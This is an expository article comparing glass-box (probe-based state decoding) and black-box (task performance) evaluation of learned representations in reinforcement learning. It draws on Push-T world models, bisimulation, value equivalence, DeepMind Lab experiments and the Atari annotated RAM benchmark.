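# Glass-box and black-box evaluation of learned representations

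## What is being judged, and the two ways to judge it

A learned representation is the vector of numbers that a trained neural network computes from its observations, such as camera images. Robots and game-playing programs often act on these vectors because raw images are large and full of detail irrelevant to the task. There are many ways to train the network, so researchers need to tell good representations from bad ones, and they have two methods for doing so. In black-box evaluation, they measure how well an agent performs a task when given the representation. In glass-box evaluation, they measure how accurately a small model can predict the true state of the environment from the representation alone.

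### The Push-T task

Push-T is a simulated task in which a round pusher has to push a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a given position and angle. Its usual form comes from *Diffusion Policy* (2023), a paper on teaching robots by imitation, which adapted it from earlier work by Florence and colleagues. In that version, the target stayed in one place, and the score was the largest share of the target area that the block covered at any point in the episode. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turned the task into a test of planning, in which the system gets an image of the desired final scene and has to make the scene match it.

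Each picture is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 20,000 recorded Push-T episodes to turn each image into 192 numbers. The training data contained images and the pusher's actions but no coordinates or rewards, so nothing fixed in advance what any of the 192 numbers should stand for. An evaluation has to judge whether those numbers are any good.

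One way to find out is to fit a linear map from the 192 numbers to the block's position, using images for which the simulator has stored that position, and test the map on new images. For LeWorldModel, the predicted and true positions correlate at 0.986. The other way is to let a planner that uses only those numbers push the block, and count how often the block reaches its goal. It did so in 96% of episodes, averaged over three training runs tested on the same 50 episodes.

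### Observations, hidden states and beliefs

The usual formal setting for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, which *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) describes roughly as follows. At time t the environment is in a state xₜ. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, which depends on xₜ but may be noisy or incomplete. It then takes an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state xₜ₊₁ with probability P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ).

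The hidden state xₜ consists of the true variables, which the experimenter knows but the agent is not given. In Push-T, these are the block's position and angle, the pusher's position, and the speeds of both. A single image shows nearly all of this, but not the speeds.

In other environments a single observation shows much less, and the agent has to rely on its history, the full record of what it has observed and done:

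hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given that history, bₜ(x) = P(xₜ = x | hₜ). If an agent starts in one of two identical-looking hallways, its belief state puts half the probability on each until it sees something that tells them apart. Each new step updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Spread the old belief forward through the dynamics, then reweight each state by how likely it makes the new observation:

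bₜ₊₁(y) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | y) · Σₓ P(y | x, aₜ) · bₜ(x)

The belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means nothing else in the history helps predict what comes next or choose the best action.

The encoder is the part of the network that turns observations into the representation, zₜ. Some encoders, such as LeWorldModel's, take one image at a time. Guo and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, so its representation can depend on the whole history and might in principle hold a belief state. A belief state is a probability distribution that follows from the rules of the environment. Training may not produce a zₜ that holds one, so this has to be tested.

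Notation in this literature is inconsistent. The letter x stands for the true state in the paper by Guo and colleagues, but for the representation in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025). Many papers also call the representation a "latent state", which makes it easy to confuse with the true state, a confusion that glass-box evaluation is supposed to clear up.

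### Reading the hidden state with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a hidden variable from the representation. They run the encoder over observations for which they know the true state, which gives them pairs (zₜ, xₜ). They fit the probe on some of the pairs and measure its errors on the rest.

The simplest kind is the linear probe, x̂ = Wz + c. It needs only 386 parameters to predict the block's two coordinates from 192 numbers. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), which reports probe scores and planning success side by side on Push-T, fits its linear probes by ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights) and tests them on a fixed 20% of the data. A multilayer probe, or MLP, adds nonlinear units between the input and output. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured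 Modeling* (2026) uses two-layer probes of width 128, fits them on 40% of the simulated episodes and tests them on the other 60%. Even one hidden layer of that width gives a probe on the 192 numbers about 25,000 parameters.

Maes and colleagues train both linear and multilayer probes because the two test for different things. If a linear probe does well, the quantity can be recovered with a weighted sum of the representation's values. If only the multilayer probe does well, the information is present but may be mixed with other information.

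Training a probe of any kind must not change the encoder. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training procedure calculates how each weight contributed to the error, passing this signal (the gradient) backwards layer by layer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. If the probe's gradient reached the encoder, the encoder would learn to store the block's position, and the test could not show whether it would have done so without the probe. So researchers stop the gradient at the representation. The simplest way is to freeze the encoder, so that its weights stay fixed while the probe trains on its output. Researchers can also train the probe alongside a network that is still learning, provided that no gradient passes between them.

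A probe score is the probe's result on held-out data. Papers use several:

| Score | Computation | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of cases in which the probe picks the right category | 1 is perfect |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 1 is perfect; more informative than accuracy when a category is rare |
| Mean squared error | Average of (x̂ − x)² | 0 is perfect; the size depends on the units |
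| R² | 1 − Σ(x − x̂)² ÷ Σ(x − x̄)² | 1 is perfect; 0 is no better than always guessing the mean |
| Pearson's r | Covariance of x̂ and x ÷ product of their standard deviations | 1 is a perfect rising line; ignores a constant offset or stretch |
| Cross-entropy loss | Average of −ln p̂(x), with p̂(x) the probability given to the true value | 0 is perfect; confident mistakes cost most |

Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. R² has no lower limit. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* reports an R² of −6.14 for a network trained without the term that stops it from giving nearly every image the same vector.

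Unlike the other scores in the table, cross-entropy grades a whole probability distribution. Guo and colleagues divided positions and orientations into discrete bins and had the probe assign a probability to each, so it could spread probability over several bins when the agent had no way to determine its location.

### How a latent world model plans

A latent world model is a network that predicts how its own representation will change after an action. It consists of an encoder and a predictor, which takes the current representation zₜ and the action aₜ and outputs a guess ẑₜ₊₁ at the next representation. Maes and colleagues train the two together to minimize the squared error ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². On its own, that objective allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and prediction is trivially perfect. LeWorldModel's training therefore adds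 a second term that pushes the vectors to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. Zhou and colleagues avoid collapse by taking a frozen encoder from DINOv2, an image network already trained on a large collection of pictures, and training only the predictor.

Once the model exists, planning on Push-T with LeWorldModel's settings goes like this:

1. The encoder turns the current image into z₁ and the goal image into a vector g.
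2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution. Each covers 25 simulator steps in five blocks of five, with two numbers per step for the pusher's movement, so a candidate plan is a list of 50 numbers.
3. The predictor starts from z₁ and rolls each candidate forward, block by block, to a predicted final representation ẑ.
4. Each candidate gets a cost, ‖ẑ − g‖², the squared distance between where the model expects to end up and where it should end up.
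5. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest candidates, computes their mean and variance, and draws 300 new candidates from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. It does this for 30 rounds. This is the cross-entropy method (which, confusingly, is a search procedure and not the loss in the table above).
6. The agent carries out the mean of the last distribution, takes a new image and plans again from there.

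Making one plan thus requires 9,000 simulated futures. The planner relies only on the distance between two vectors of 192 numbers and never uses the block's coordinates.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a software platform for running such tests, describes the standard protocol, which takes the start and the goal from the same recorded episode. The simulator starts at one frame, and a later frame is the goal image. The recorded agent got from one to the other, so a failure can't be blamed on an unreachable goal. In the LeWorldModel tests, the goal is reachable within 25 steps and the agent has 50, enough for two full plans.

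*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two criteria for reaching the goal. The looser one requires the block to end within 20 units of its goal position, on a canvas 512 units wide, and within 20 degrees of its goal angle. The official one applies the 20-unit limit to the joint position error of the block and pusher, so the pusher must also finish in the right place.

The success rate over many episodes is the task score. On the stable-worldmodel platform, LeWorldModel reaches 94% and DINO-WM 92%. A policy trained only to imitate the recorded actions, with no world model, reaches 75%, which shows that many Push-T episodes can be solved without planning. In reinforcement learning more broadly, the task score is usually the return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, often with later rewards discounted. Echchahed and Castro call this the most common way to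 evaluate a representation.

Given a probe score and a task score for each of several models, we can check whether the two scores agree. The usual measure is a rank correlation (Spearman's, unless a paper specifies another), a number from −1 to 1 that shows how similarly the two scores rank the models.

### Where the two names come from

Guo and four co-authors at DeepMind introduced the terms "glass-box" and "black-box" for this contrast in November 2018. They observed that earlier work had mostly judged representations indirectly, by performance on a supervised or reinforcement learning task. They called this the black-box approach and granted that it can show whether a representation is useful for a particular task. But they objected that it does not show whether the representation encodes a belief state, or whether it has learned anything general enough to transfer to other tasks. Their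 glass-box approach predicts the true state directly from the representation. They tested it in a toy grid and in simulated 3D rooms and mazes.

Four of the five used the term again three months later in *World Discovery Models* (Azar, Piot and colleagues, 2019). The paper presents a curiosity-driven agent and uses the probe's cross-entropy to measure how much of its world the agent has discovered. The term doesn't seem to have spread far beyond that group, although the practice certainly has. Echchahed and Castro sort evaluation methods by whether they need access to the true states, and Maes and colleagues simply refer to probing and planning performance.

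A glass-box evaluator looks only at the vector that comes out of the encoder. The term "glass-box" can also mislead, because it suggests following the computation inside the network, as in interpretability research. An evaluation that uses a probe is not glass-box if it doesn't use the true state. For example, some researchers train probes to predict the reward or the action that an expert would take, and Echchahed and Castro list these under methods that don't use the true states.

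Glass-box evaluation proper needs the true state for every observation used to train or score the probe. Azar and colleagues state that this is possible only in artificial or controlled environments, where the experimenter has the real state and can withhold it from the agent. In practice, the true state comes from a simulator, which can output every coordinate, or from labels that someone collects with extra sensors or by hand.

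Black-box evaluation needs less ground-truth data than glass-box evaluation, though the difference is smaller on simulated Push-T than on real hardware. In simulation, the success check compares the block's true pose with the goal pose, so it reads the same simulator variables that a probe would train on, but only to decide whether the run succeeded. *Diffusion Policy* also tests Push-T on a physical robot arm, where a run succeeds if the block's final overlap with the target exceeds the lowest overlap in the human demonstrations. One overhead picture at the end of the run is enough to measure the final overlap, whereas a probe for the block's position would need a measured position for every frame.

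## The case for judging by task performance

People build learned representations for agents to use, so black-box evaluation judges a representation by how well an agent performs with it. If the agent does well, the representation must contain what the task needs. *S-RL Toolbox* (Raffin, Hill et al., 2018) calls this the most practical and most relevant way to evaluate a representation, but warns against relying on it alone because reinforcement learning is resource-intensive and unstable.

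Raffin and colleagues' toolbox is a set of simulated robot tasks, including one in which a small car has to reach a target whose position changes between episodes. They trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm on several representations, for two million steps each. Given the true positions of the car and the target, the agent's average reward was 229.7 per episode. With an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, the average was 138.5. With an untrained network with random weights, it was 163.4. Someone who looked only at the rebuilt images could easily have missed that the autoencoder did worse than random weights. Raffin and colleagues noticed that autoencoders leave out very small objects, and that their representations can jump abruptly even when the reconstruction error is low, which hinders the agent.

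As measures of task performance, Echchahed and Castro consider not only an agent's final return but also how many interactions it needs to get close to the best possible return and how well its return holds up in unfamiliar environments. They argue that too much information in a representation slows learning, while too little prevents the agent from reaching the best policy.

### The standard protocol

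The usual experiment is to pretrain an encoder, attach a new policy to it, train that policy on a task, and repeat with several random seeds. Kim, Lee and colleagues ran this experiment on Atari games in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Every pretraining method used the same image network and the same 10 million transitions from 50 games, recorded while another agent was learning to play. The methods differed in what they trained the network to predict, such as masked parts of the image, the player's next action or future rewards.

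The researchers then froze the image encoder and replaced the layers above it with untrained ones. They trained the new layers separately for each game, once by imitation on 50,000 frames of expert play and once by reinforcement learning with 50,000 interactions. They scaled each game's score against a reference agent and reported the interquartile mean over three seeds, which averages the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of any one unusual run. They compared the pretrained encoders with a frozen encoder with random weights and a network trained from scratch with nothing frozen. The encoders pretrained on video slightly beat the network trained from scratch, even though their weights were frozen.

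A policy trained on a frozen encoder can use only what the encoder already extracts, so its score reflects the representation as it stands. Fine-tuning changes the encoder to suit the task, so the score reflects how good a starting point the encoder was, and can differ widely from the frozen score. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a robot policy built on DINOv2 succeeded in 97.0% of simulated manipulation trials when the encoder trained along with the policy, and in 77.2% when it was frozen. An encoder that started from random weights and trained on the task reached 78.1%. *TD-JEPA* (2025) reports that frozen representations could outperform full fine-tuning in a maze task but limited the agent's performance in a set of standard control tasks. There are also practical reasons to freeze. *SegDAC* (2025) notes that updating a large encoder during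 reinforcement learning is slow and often unstable, and can damage what the encoder learned in pretraining.

When researchers compare encoders by task performance, they try to change only the encoder. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loads different pretrained encoders into the same agents and starts nearly everything else from scratch. With one of its two agents, the paper's own method also transfers the first layer of each value network, so that comparison isolates the encoder slightly less well. A task score also always depends partly on the seeds and the policy learner. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), the same frozen DINOv2 features gave a success rate of 0.72 with one learning algorithm and 0.88 with another.

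### Bisimulation

The case for judging by task performance is also theoretical, not just a matter of convenience and common sense. A good representation may discard much of the hidden state, so a test that rewards keeping all of it measures the wrong thing.

A car's cameras see clouds, buildings and the colours of other cars. An encoder that has to reconstruct the images must store all of this, while a driver can ignore it. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used an older idea called bisimulation to define what an agent can ignore. Two states s and s′ are bisimilar if, for every action a,

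R(s, a) = R(s′, a), and

P(G | s, a) = P(G | s′, a) for every group G of bisimilar states.

In words, the two states give the same immediate reward and lead to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. An agent can therefore treat them as one state without losing any reward. The second condition matters because a variable can affect later rewards without affecting the immediate one. In the version of Push-T that scores only how much of the target the block covers, the pusher's position has no direct effect on the score, but it determines where the block can go next. The representation therefore has to keep the pusher's position, though it can discard the colour of the table.

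Exact equality is too strict for continuous states, where tiny differences would keep everything apart. The bisimulation metric replaces it with a distance:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ]

Here c is a weight between 0 and 1, and W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution of next states into the other when d measures the distance between states. If an encoder merges states that lie within ε of one another, the optimal value of any state changes by at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where γ is the discount factor. With γ and c both at 0.9, the bound is 200ε, which is loose but shrinks to zero with ε.

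Zhang and colleagues trained encoders so that distances between vectors matched a version of this metric. A reconstruction-based method generally did best on simulated robots against plain backgrounds, but the bisimulation encoder did substantially better than the other methods when natural video played behind the robots. In a driving simulator, its agent covered 179 metres on average, against 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels. These results suggest that discarding irrelevant state helps when there is a lot of it.

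*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds a bisimulation objective to a latent world model to suppress visual features that don't matter for the task. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that calculating distances between transition distributions still takes a lot of computation.

Ordinary training doesn't produce this ideal by itself. In *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021) trained a network to estimate the return of each action in a small grid world with one irrelevant feature. They compared distances inside the network with the bisimulation metric. The correlation rose early in training but never reached 1, then fell as the network began to group states by their estimated returns.

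Grouping states by expected return discards even more information than bisimulation does. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) orders representations by how much they must retain. A representation that works as a belief state, predicting rewards and future observations, always contains enough to predict rewards and its own next value, which is roughly what bisimulation requires. That in turn is always enough to determine the optimal return of each action. Neither implication holds in reverse, so the belief state, which Guo and colleagues wanted to find in their networks, is more than an agent needs to act well. Albers and colleagues caution that a very coarse grouping may be enough to express the best policy but not to learn it.

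### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked a similar question about models of the environment: how wrong can a model be before planning with it suffers? A planner that works with values uses its model through one calculation, the Bellman update. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to each state, the update is

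T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ · v(S′) ],

which is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state where the agent lands. A learned model has its own version, T̃_π, calculated from the rewards and transitions that it predicts. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

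Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. A model that predicts the right reward, but always predicts a third state worth 5, is wrong about what happens next, yet it produces the same update. Now add to V a second function that gives those three states the values 0, 10 and 8. The true average is still 5 but the model gives 8, so it fails on the second function.

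Adding functions and policies thus rules out models, and Grimm and colleagues prove that enough of both rule out every model except the true one. The number needed can be large. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. By their formula, ten independent value functions, combined with policies that cover all four actions, may leave 36,000 of these undetermined, while 100 such functions leave none.

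They argue that a network of limited size should devote its capacity to what the planner will use. In small test environments, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions accurately, especially when they restricted the models' capacity. They also argue that the principle underlies MuZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and Atari games with a model that predicts only rewards, values and actions. But their proofs take the state as given, and they leave open whether value equivalence also shows how to learn a state representation.

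### An example with ten variables

If a good representation may discard state, then averaging a probe score over all the state variables can rank a worse representation above a better one. Suppose the state is ten dials, each showing a random digit that is redrawn after every step. The agent has ten buttons, numbered 0 to 9. It earns a reward of 1 for pressing the button that matches the last digit of the sum of the first two dials, and 0 otherwise. The other eight dials never affect the reward.

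Encoder A keeps the first two dials and drops the rest. A probe reads those two perfectly and has to guess the others, so it gets each of the others right one time in ten. Its mean accuracy is (2 × 1.0 + 8 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.28. Encoder B keeps the other eight dials, and its mean is much higher, at (8 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.82. But those eight dials carry no information about the first two, so any policy on B will press the right button only one time in ten, however long it trains, while a policy on A can press it every time.

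An even smaller encoder, C, keeps only the last digit of the sum. Bisimulation requires only this, because dial settings that share that digit have the same reward for every button and the same random future. Knowing the digit doesn't narrow down either dial, so a probe does no better than chance on all ten.

| Encoder | Keeps | Mean probe accuracy | Best possible average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
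| A | Dials 1 and 2 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| B | Dials 3 to 10 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| C | Last digit of dial 1 + dial 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

The example is contrived. Real state variables usually carry information about each other, and a careful evaluator would report ten accuracies instead of one average. Those accuracies would show what B is missing, but only to someone who already knew that the first two dials mattered, and C would still look empty.

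### Who decides what counts as the state

Besides needing fewer labels, an evaluator who uses a task score does not have to decide which variables belong in the hidden state. In *S-RL Toolbox*, Raffin and colleagues generally define the true state as the robot's absolute position when the target is fixed and its position relative to the target when the target moves. But for the car with a moving target, they count the positions of the car and target as four separate variables. Both choices are reasonable, and the same representation could score differently under each.

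Black-box evaluation still relies on human judgement to design the reward. For their driving task, Zhang and colleagues rewarded progress along the highway, penalized collisions, and added a penalty for steering because they found it helped. But someone who designs a reward only has to specify what the agent should achieve, without working out every variable that this depends on.

Judging representations by task performance takes a lot of computation. Each of those driving runs took 12 hours on a graphics card, which is one reason some researchers instead use probes for the reward, which need less computation.

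### What happens on the next task

A representation that keeps only what one reward depends on may be useless for a different one. If the reward in the dial example changes to one for naming the first dial, encoder C becomes useless, while encoder A still works.

Zhang and colleagues describe when this should happen. Their encoder keeps everything that causally influences the reward, so it should transfer to any new reward that depends on some of the same things. They trained an encoder on a simulated walking robot, froze it, and found that new policies could use it to stand and to run. They say it would not transfer to picking up objects, because an encoder trained for walking would have learned to ignore them.

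Kim and colleagues tested this more broadly on Atari games. Pretraining on rewards gave the best results on the 50 games used for pretraining. On ten new games of similar types, and on five with entirely different mechanics, it did worse than pretraining on video or on demonstrations. So the objection is real, at least for encoders trained to fit rewards.

Discarded state may not always be to blame. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) trained MuZero on ten robot-arm tasks. It succeeded 97.6% of the time on those tasks and 26.5% of the time on new ones, without further training. With 45 training tasks, it succeeded 77.2% of the time on those and 17.7% on new ones. The researchers then added a loss for reconstructing the images, which pushes the network to keep what it sees whether or not it affects the reward. Success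 on new tasks was practically unchanged, at 25.0% with ten training tasks and 18.5% with 45. Among other explanations, they suggest that the agent first has to find out what the new reward is, which no representation can supply.

Another of their results fits value equivalence less well. They tested MuZero on Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, using new levels of games it already knew, so the rewards worked in the same way. Its normalized score was 0.50. Also training it to predict its own future representations raised the score to 0.64, and training it to reconstruct images raised it to 0.57. A player needs to know where its character will be, but when they trained a separate decoder on the original MuZero's representation in a game called Chaser, it could precisely recover the character's position only at the current step, not five steps ahead. The reward may well define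 what a representation should keep but be too weak a signal to teach it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model also becomes unreliable when it evaluates policies unlike those it was trained on, which limits how far planning can improve on the training policies.

An encoder can also learn to discard parts of the state without being trained for a particular reward. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, trained agents to acquire as many distinguishable skills as possible, with no task reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the resulting representation leaves out anything that the agent can't influence and that doesn't affect the things it can influence. In their experiments with added noise, the representation was roughly a thousand times more sensitive to the real state than to the noise.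 New agents trained on the frozen representation got much higher rewards than agents given the raw, noisy state. The guarantee that the representation keeps everything relevant to control is narrower, since it requires deterministic dynamics and a well-connected environment.

Most of this evidence counts against training an encoder on a single reward. It is much weaker evidence against judging encoders by task performance. Kim and colleagues found the weakness of reward-based pretraining by measuring task scores on games that the encoders had never seen. An evaluator who worries about transfer can do the same and add more tasks. But each task limits what an encoder may discard, and an encoder that had to work for every possible task could discard nothing, because for any two states it merges, someone can define a task that gives a reward in one and not in the other.

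## The case for decoding the hidden state

When an evaluator doesn't know which tasks an encoder will have to support, success on every task tested won't show whether the encoder has dropped information that another task needs. Glass-box evaluation looks for the state variables directly in the representation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that a representation from which the full state can be recovered has enough information for any task defined on that state.

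Guo and colleagues objected that a task score doesn't reveal a belief state, and their objection applies even when there is only one task. Suppose an agent starts in one of two identical-looking hallways, each with a reward at the far end. An agent that always walks forward collects the reward every time, even if it has no information about its location. An agent with a perfect belief state gets the same return. An evaluator has to examine what the agents' representations contain to tell them apart.

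### The DeepMind Lab experiments

Guo and colleagues trained recurrent networks in DeepMind Lab, a collection of simulated 3D rooms, mazes and landscapes that the agent sees in first person. They used no reward and gathered all the data with a random policy, which picked an action and repeated it one to five times. The networks differed in what they were trained to predict.

In frame prediction, the network takes its current representation and the next action and generates the next image, pixel by pixel. Contrastive predictive coding, or CPC, never generates an image. The network only has to recognize the real future among alternatives. In the action-conditioned version, this works as follows:

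1. A convolutional network compresses each image of 84 by 84 pixels into 512 numbers.
2. A recurrent network combines these with the previous action and updates the representation, which also has 512 numbers.
3. A second recurrent network starts from that representation and takes in the actions that the agent went on to perform, over a randomly chosen number of steps up to a limit.
4. A classifier receives the result together with one compressed image, and has to tell whether this is the real observation from that future step or a random one from the same training batch.

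In plain CPC, the second recurrent network gets zeros in place of the actions. The researchers tested each version of CPC with limits of 1 and 30 steps, which made four methods. Frame prediction was the fifth.

The experiments tested the methods in four environments. "Fixed" is a room whose objects are always in the same places. "Room" and "maze" have a constant layout but put the objects in new places every episode. "Terrain" is a hilly landscape whose map, including the objects, comes from a finite set. Separate probes, each with two hidden layers of 512 units, predicted the agent's current and past positions and orientations, and the positions of the objects it had not yet collected. The probes also received the agent's starting position and orientation, so a good score for current position mostly meant that the representation encoded how the agent had moved from there.

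The losses for current position and orientation, averaged over two seeds on new episodes, were as follows (lower is better):

| Method | Fixed | Room | Maze | Terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | 0.118 | 0.517 | 0.178 | 1.831 |
| CPC, 1 step | 0.579 | 2.010 | 0.622 | 3.393 |
| CPC, 30 steps | 0.562 | 0.482 | 0.244 | 2.280 |
| Action-conditioned CPC, 1 step | 0.689 | 2.274 | 0.638 | 3.348 |
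| Action-conditioned CPC, 30 steps | 0.240 | 0.689 | 0.182 | 1.589 |

The probe for terrain had to choose among 100 grid cells and four orientations, so a uniform prediction over all 400 combinations would give a loss of ln 400, or about 6.0. A loss of 3.348 corresponds to a probability of about 0.035 (as a geometric mean) for the right combination, and a loss of 1.589 to about 0.20. Even the best method therefore left a good deal of uncertainty in terrain, while its loss of 0.182 in the maze corresponds to a probability of 0.83.

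Predicting 30 steps ahead clearly helped CPC. Guo and colleagues take its poor one-step results as evidence that a contrastive objective lets the network ignore details that frame prediction would force it to keep. The order of the best methods is less certain. In terrain, the ranges for action-conditioned CPC at 30 steps (±0.358) and frame prediction (±0.162) overlap, and there were only two seeds. For past positions in terrain, both 30-step versions of CPC did slightly better than frame prediction (about 0.34 against 0.41, where lower is better).

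Guo and colleagues also looked for signs of a belief state. In a toy grid world, the agent moved at random and saw only a five-by-five window around itself. Early on, while the agent saw only empty floor, the probe's predictions ruled out only the positions that were incompatible with the agent's movements. When the top wall came into view at step 32 of one episode, the prediction immediately narrowed to three neighbouring states, then settled on one about 20 steps later. In a 3D version with two parallel hallways, where the probe was not given the starting position, it divided its probability between the hallways until the agent was near the exit and could look out. This happened with frame prediction and with both 30-step versions of CPC. The evidence consists of example episodes rather than losses, but returns could not have supplied it because these environments gave no reward.

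### What the probes found about objects

For object positions, the probe makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each grid cell, so the losses are on a different scale. Every method's loss was between 0.040 and 0.049 in the fixed room and between 0.481 and 0.498 in the room with random placement. Guo and colleagues concluded that none of the representations held information about the randomly placed objects, and that the low losses in the fixed room probably came from the probe memorizing where the objects always were. In terrain, they suspect that the representation identifies the map and the probe has learned where that map's objects are.

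Anyone who had tested only the fixed room would have credited the encoder with information the probe had memorized. Guo and colleagues caught this because they also had a similar environment in which memorizing could not work. Researchers have since developed controls for this problem.

They hypothesized that the objects were missing because they took up little of the image, so a network that predicts future observations would gain little predictive accuracy by encoding them. To test this, they built two versions of a small room with two visually different objects in random places. In one version, the agent could not interact with the objects. In the other, touching an object teleported the agent back to its starting point, which abruptly changed what it saw.

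| Method | Object loss without teleporting | Object loss with teleporting |
|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | 0.148 | 0.108 |
| CPC, 30 steps | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| Action-conditioned CPC, 30 steps | 0.164 | 0.086 |

When touching an object did not cause teleporting, the probe could locate an object only while it was in view. When touching an object did cause teleporting, the probe could still locate the objects after the agent had turned away and moved elsewhere. If the agent had seen only one of the two objects, the probe's predictions for the other excluded places where the agent had looked and found nothing.

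This is probably the best result in the paper. The researchers used a probe to find a specific gap in what the networks had learned, proposed a cause, changed one thing about the environment, and saw the gap shrink for all three methods. A low task score might have revealed that something was wrong, but it wouldn't have identified the objects as the problem, and the score would have been low only if someone had designed a task that needed them.

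The other failure Guo and colleagues report was in decoding the agent's own position. The room with randomly placed objects measures 9 by 10 units and is almost symmetric. Only faint pulses of light moving along the walls distinguish one side from the other, and none of the methods consistently used them. In the example episode they show, the probe divided its probability among mirrored positions. An even split between two positions gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. CPC without actions did slightly better here than the action-conditioned version, and they were unsure why.

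The study did not include control, so no agent acted on these representations. The experiments support the claim that probes can reveal a belief state, but they do not test whether a representation with a good probe score helps across tasks, which remained a hope for future work.

Two years later, much of the same team reported both kinds of score in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a method called PBL. PBL trains the agent's representation to predict encodings of future observations, and trains those encodings to predict the agent's representation. To see what training the encodings adds, the team put a single red cube in a random place in a small room and compared PBL with a version in which an untrained network supplied the encodings. With either method, a probe could locate the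 cube shortly after the agent had seen it, but once the agent had looked away for some time, the probe did much better with PBL. PBL also got higher task scores on a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks. The two kinds of evaluation agreed, though a comparison of two methods is weak evidence that they usually do.

### The Atari benchmark

Every research group that probes its own environments chooses its own variables, so the scores are hard to compare. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, built a shared benchmark from old video games. An Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes of memory, where programmers stored values such as the positions of characters, the score and the current room number. The usual Atari simulator gives access to those bytes, but without labels. Anand and colleagues worked out what the bytes meant from annotated copies of the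 games' code, and labelled 308 variables in 22 games, including five in Pitfall and 41 in Asteroids. They called the result the Atari Annotated RAM Interface.

Each variable has its own linear classifier, as is usual for probes. Each variable is a byte, so its classifier chooses among 256 classes. The classifier trains on 35,000 frames, with 5,000 more for validation and 10,000 for testing. Anand and colleagues removed variables that hardly changed and made sure that no frame appeared in both the training and test data. They averaged the F1 scores first within categories such as "small objects" and then across categories.

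Their comparison included four trained encoders. The first was a variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution for each number in the representation instead of a single value. The second predicted the pixels of the next frame, and the third used CPC, a contrastive method. The fourth was their own method, ST-DIM, which is also contrastive but has to match small patches of consecutive frames, so it can't succeed by keeping only a few prominent features of the whole image.

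They also included three baselines to show what the numbers mean. A majority classifier always guesses the most common value and doesn't look at the representation. An untrained encoder has random weights. A supervised network learns the encoder and the classifier together from the labels, to give an idea of the best achievable score. With data from a random player, the F1 scores were:

| Encoder | Mean of 22 games | Freeway | Montezuma's Revenge | Yars' Revenge | Small objects, all games |
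|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority classifier | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Pixel prediction | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| CPC | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Supervised | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

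The untrained network beat the autoencoder on average and in nine of the 22 games. In Freeway, training the autoencoder reduced the score from 0.50 to 0.01, no better than guessing the most common value. The untrained network also narrowly beat CPC in Freeway and pixel prediction in Yars' Revenge. Anand and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network's structure preserves a lot of useful information about an image even before training. A score of 0.58 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because an untrained encoder gets 0.44.

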